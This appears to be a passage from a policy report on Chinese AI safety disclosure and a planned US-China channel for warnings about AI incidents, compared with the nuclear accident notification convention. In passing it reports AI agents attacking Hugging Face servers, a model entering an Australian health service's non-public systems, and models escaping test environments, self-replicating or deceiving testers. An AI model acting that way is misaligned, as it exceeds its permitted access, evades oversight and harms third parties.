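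Some developers may have too few safety staff to produce more risk information. Most of the people who wrote Z.ai's risk guide came from Concordia AI, which suggests that Z.ai has limited capacity, though it may have wanted outside expertise. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biology are slow and need specialists. But Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 through more than 1,500 CyberGym tasks and tested two competitors on ExploitGym. A company that can do this could also measure how often its model refuses dangerous requests and publish the rate in the same table.

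The most important reason is probably that no domestic rule requires developers to publish. Chinese legal experts, writing in *Science* with employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that China's AI rules focus on service providers and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. According to AI Safety in China, they urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier models. The company employees are unlikely to have signed that appeal if they thought the law forbade such transparency.

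The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who helped draft a model AI law, has said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. ChinAI reported that she described the system as depending mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. A developer can meet these expectations without telling the public anything.

Western experience suggests that developers disclose more about safety when the law requires it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Legal duties are only part of the explanation, because several of these companies had published frameworks before any law required it, and Mistral received an F for its framework despite being based in the EU. Still, a Chinese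 rule requiring developers to publish safety results would probably change more than relaxing secrecy law would.

Chinese companies have reason to fear foreign sanctions. American officials have accused Alibaba and Z.ai of military ties, which both companies deny, and a report that a model is good at cyberattacks could strengthen the case for restrictions. Yet Z.ai, which the United States put on its export blacklist in January 2025, has since been more open about its models' hacking abilities than its Chinese competitors, perhaps because it felt it had little left to lose. Alibaba has more reason to fear that a frank report would be used against it, because it has a large cloud business abroad.

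## Government channels for warnings about AI incidents

Chinese secrecy, data and export laws restrict transfers that officials have not approved, but the government can approve them. In September 2026 it agreed to set up a channel with the United States for communicating about AI incidents. The ministry in case 4 is the kind of body that would use it. Neither government has published rules for the channel, so officials would have to improvise much of any warning.

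### From an American proposal to an agreement

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

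Bessent soon went further and told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline. He hoped to discuss protocols for runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026). Beijing did not confirm the hotline at first. When a New York Times reporter asked about it on 24 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred to earlier statements on the trade talks and suggested asking the department in charge, Yicai (2026) reported.

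The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. It called the agreement a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced it on 26 September. According to the English version of Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The Chinese statement had three sentences on AI and did not mention a hotline, a threshold or a duty to report.

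The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter if American officials reserve the channel for the most advanced models, since an ordinary commercial agent can also damage foreign servers.

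*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, connected the agreement with a near miss at sea. CNN reported on 18 September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has publicly linked the incident to the channel, and the evidence for a connection is mainly the dates.

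### What happened in November

Bessent described the American plans on 10 November in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command, and he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that China's public summary did not include testing before release.

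Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported.

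The most specific result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes beyond Xi and President Biden's 2024 position, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains only the general sentence about human control.

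It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date. Neither the Chinese account of the summit nor Bessent's reported comments afterwards mention such a round or any progress on the incident channel, and no outcome had been published by early December. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

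### Triggers, operators, deadlines and content

An alert system needs a threshold, because minor AI failures are so common that two governments reporting all of them to each other would soon stop reading the reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting outside human control by 9 August 2026, according to Wang Zhiyuan. It counted 306 in July, or about ten a day, and most caused no real damage.

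According to Wang Zhiyuan's summary, American press reports suggest that the threshold for a warning would be a serious threat to national security. Examples included sabotage by an out-of-control AI, help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on critical facilities. In November, Bessent described a wider arrangement in which either government would quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

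The choice could matter for accidents like OpenAI's in July, when about 700 of its agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Washington might have had to tell Beijing about the attack under Bessent's description, but under the national security threshold, American officials could have called it a private matter between two American companies. A Chinese ministry could reason the same way about an accident that stayed inside China.

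The governments have also not announced who would judge whether an incident passes the threshold. According to Wang Zhiyuan, China wants reciprocity and fears that the United States would write the definition alone. But if each side judges its own incidents, the channel adds little, because officials can already call each other when they choose.

It is just as uncertain who would operate the channel. The US Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but it also administers financial sanctions, which may worry a Chinese company whose accident is the subject of the call. On the Chinese side, the talks grew out of He Lifeng's trade negotiations, and the commerce ministry confirmed them. That ministry has no particular expertise in AI accidents and would have to get its information from the Cyberspace Administration or another agency.

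No published text sets a deadline, lists the facts that a warning must contain or describes what the recipient should do. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning with too little detail could increase that risk. If Beijing told Washington only that a Chinese AI agent was breaking into American power companies, American officials might well suspect a cover story for a deliberate attack.

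The channel also excludes countries other than China and the United States. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026. If a Chinese model did the same, the agreement would give Australia no right to a warning. Australia would have to rely on the Chinese government to warn it or on the US government to share what it had been told.

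### The duty to notify nuclear accidents

China has accepted a much more precise duty to report nuclear accidents. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, which the Soviet Union did not announce until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. China joined in 1987. Like the International Health Regulations, the convention obliges a government to report a danger that began on its own territory.

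Article 1 applies when radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to escape, from a covered facility or activity, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another country's radiological safety. The state must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inform the agency itself. Article 7 requires each country to name a contact point that is available at all times.

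Article 5 lists what the notifying state must provide, as far as it has the information. Most of the items have a rough equivalent in AI.

| Required for a nuclear accident | Equivalent for an AI accident | Likely objection in China |
|---|---|---|
| Time, location and nature | When it began and what the system is doing | Few, if the warning omits the laboratory's name |
| Facility or activity involved | The developer and the model | Embarrassment, or a military sponsor |
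| Assumed or established cause | The failed safeguard or the mistake in training | Technical secrets and blame |
| Character of the release | The software it attacks and the methods it uses | Unrepaired flaws and attack methods |
| Protective measures | What the laboratory has shut down and what others should block | Few |

The convention lets a state send incomplete information and add to it later. It also lets the state mark information as confidential, which restricts how the recipient may use it. An AI agreement could borrow both rules. The confidentiality rule would be especially useful in China, where an agency must sign a confidentiality agreement before giving a foreign party a state secret. If the two governments agreed on the terms of confidentiality in advance, officials would not have to negotiate them during an accident.

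But the convention has no penalties, and China declared that it would not be bound by the clause sending disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. The duty to notify also leaves out many events that neighbouring countries would want to know about. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, a French company working with the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong, had warned the American government of an "imminent radiological threat". Chinese regulators replied that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and that nothing had leaked outside. If that account was right, the convention did not require China to notify anyone.

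Foreign officials heard about the problem at Taishan early because a foreign company was working there. Few Chinese AI laboratories have a foreign partner, so an agreement that required notification only after damage crossed a border would miss the accidents that foreign governments are least able to discover. An AI agreement would also have to cover near misses, such as a model that gets out of its test environment before engineers stop it.

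### Case 4, from the laboratory to Washington

Before the ministry in case 4 can warn anyone abroad, the information has to pass through several hands.

| Step | Who acts | Published deadline | Where delay is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | The laboratory | 1 to 4 hours, if the rules cover it | The laboratory decides that they do not |
| Tell the national regulator | A provincial cyberspace office | 1 hour for the two gravest levels | The office grades the incident too low |
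| Settle whether it is secret | The ministry and the secrecy administration | Up to 20 working days in unclear cases | No list covers it, or agencies disagree |
| Approve the release | The ministry, perhaps with other bodies and the Party leadership | None | Each body waits for another to take responsibility |
| Send the warning | Not announced | None | Nobody knows which office should call |

The reporting duty comes from the Cyberspace Administration's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. A private laboratory must report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. If the incident is grave, the office must tell the national regulator within another hour, so on paper the regulator could know five hours after the laboratory does. An operator of critical infrastructure has only one hour to report, and a body belonging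 to a central ministry has two.

These measures cover harm to networks, systems and data, and they grade an incident partly by figures such as direct losses above 5 million yuan or a leak of personal information on more than 1 million people. An agent that wrecks a bank's servers easily qualifies, but a model that deceives its testers, or copies itself to another machine in the same building, may cause no harm of these kinds. The duty to report security defects within 24 hours might not apply either, because it concerns products and services and the model may be unreleased. The longest delay could therefore come at the start, while engineers disagree about whether an incident has occurred.

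Classification takes little time if the ministry can leave the matter unclassified, but a defence agency that paid for the work could hold up the warning by refusing consent. The published rules set no deadline for approving a release, so an official who urgently needs approval would do best to go to someone senior enough to overrule the other agencies.

That person would probably rank above the ministry. Senior approval could take an hour if the leadership already knew of the danger, but weeks if the first reports were ambiguous, because officials would want the laboratory to confirm them before they told the leadership.

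### What officials could leave out

A short message would get through these steps faster than a full incident record. The ministry could omit the laboratory's name, the sponsor, the users' data, the model weights and any account of the cause. For an accident confined to the laboratory, the ministry might need to say only that a model had escaped a test environment, that staff had shut it down, and that developers of similar systems should check a certain kind of safeguard.

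The warning has to include much more detail if the system has reached the internet. Foreign defenders would need to know when it began, which software it attacks, which network addresses it uses and how to recognise it. These details are more sensitive, particularly if the agent exploits a flaw that nobody has fixed. The ministry could give Washington the addresses and recommended protective measures immediately, but let the laboratory report the flaw to the product's maker first, as the 2021 rules on software flaws allow.

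Removing details from a warning does not help if the fact that an accident happened is itself secret. For other cases, officials could agree in advance on an unclassified form for first warnings, with blanks for the time, the affected systems and the recommended action. Filling in a form that superiors have already approved also carries less personal risk than writing a new message to a foreign government.

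American officials would ask questions after the first message, and the process would slow down again because each answer about the cause or the model could need a new review. They would also want evidence, such as logs, that the danger was over. Chinese regulators eventually gave American inspectors complete audit papers, but only after a formal agreement between the governments. The incident channel would need similar terms for exchanges after an alert.

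### The association as a technical counterpart

Diplomats and trade negotiators cannot judge whether a model has escaped control, so each government needs technical staff whom the other side can question. The United States has CAISI, which tests models. The closest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It brings together organisations such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI laboratory and CAICT.

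The association mainly represents China in international discussions on AI safety. It has no announced mandate to test models before release, and no known power to demand a company's records or investigate an accident. Several of its members test models, but the association does not automatically receive the Shanghai laboratory's results. If a foreign institute asked the association for an incident record, it would usually not have one.

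The association could still be useful before an accident, and it is much better suited to limited technical exchanges than to emergency calls. Its experts could compare testing methods with CAISI and agree on definitions of terms such as "escape" or "self-replication". Both sides could rehearse on open models, whose weights they already have, without involving state secrets. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

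In an emergency, the association's experts could explain a warning that the government had already approved. They would need clearance to see the underlying record, and foreign officials would need to know whether an answer was official or only a scientist's opinion. A formal role in the channel would make an answer's status clear. A right to test unreleased models would help more, since the experts could then answer from their own knowledge, but it would also make the association part of the state's secrecy system and subject its staff to stricter limits on foreign contacts.

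### Does Beijing mean it?

One reason to believe Beijing is that it has publicly worried about losing control of AI. Xi raised the subject in Washington and Shenzhen, and the state security minister expressed the same concern in a September 2026 article. The minister's view carries some weight because his ministry investigates leaks. An official who fears prosecution for warning Washington would be safer if the security services regarded such warnings as protecting China.

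Beijing also has a self-interested reason to send warnings. A Chinese model that attacked American infrastructure could provoke retaliation if Washington thought Beijing had ordered it, and a quick message might prevent that. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system requires only a recognition of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. He recommended named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, none of which the two governments have announced yet.

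Sceptics can point out that Beijing carefully avoided the word "hotline". After the September summit, Xinhua reported, Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the bilateral dialogue. This commits China to talking, but talking at scheduled meetings is much easier than admitting to an accident within hours. Wang Zhiyuan concluded that China had accepted the dialogue but held back on the hotline, although the foreign ministry's statement of 26 September does accept a channel in some form.

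Earlier crisis lines are not an encouraging precedent. Lim and Kok recalled that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Beijing would not take a call then, but case 4 would require it to make one. That may be easier because the caller controls the timing and content, but it is also harder because the caller is admitting a failure.

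American conduct also gives Beijing reasons for mistrust. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen summit, and after the summit Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could reasonably expect Washington to cite an honest accident report to justify further restrictions.

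George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, thought that substantive progress would come only after Washington and Beijing had built trust. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy similarly argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the alert system would be easy to set up but doubted that the governments would use it effectively. He also noted that the arrangement left out the AI companies, even though they will normally be the first to know about an incident.

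Chinese officials probably both worry about losing control of AI and mistrust Washington. If so, Beijing is most likely to send a warning when foreigners can already see the damage or when silence might look like an attack. It is least likely to report an accident that nobody outside the laboratory has noticed. Small steps would be better evidence of its intentions than more statements by its leaders. China could name the office that answers the line, take part in a test call, or report a minor incident that it had no need to disclose.
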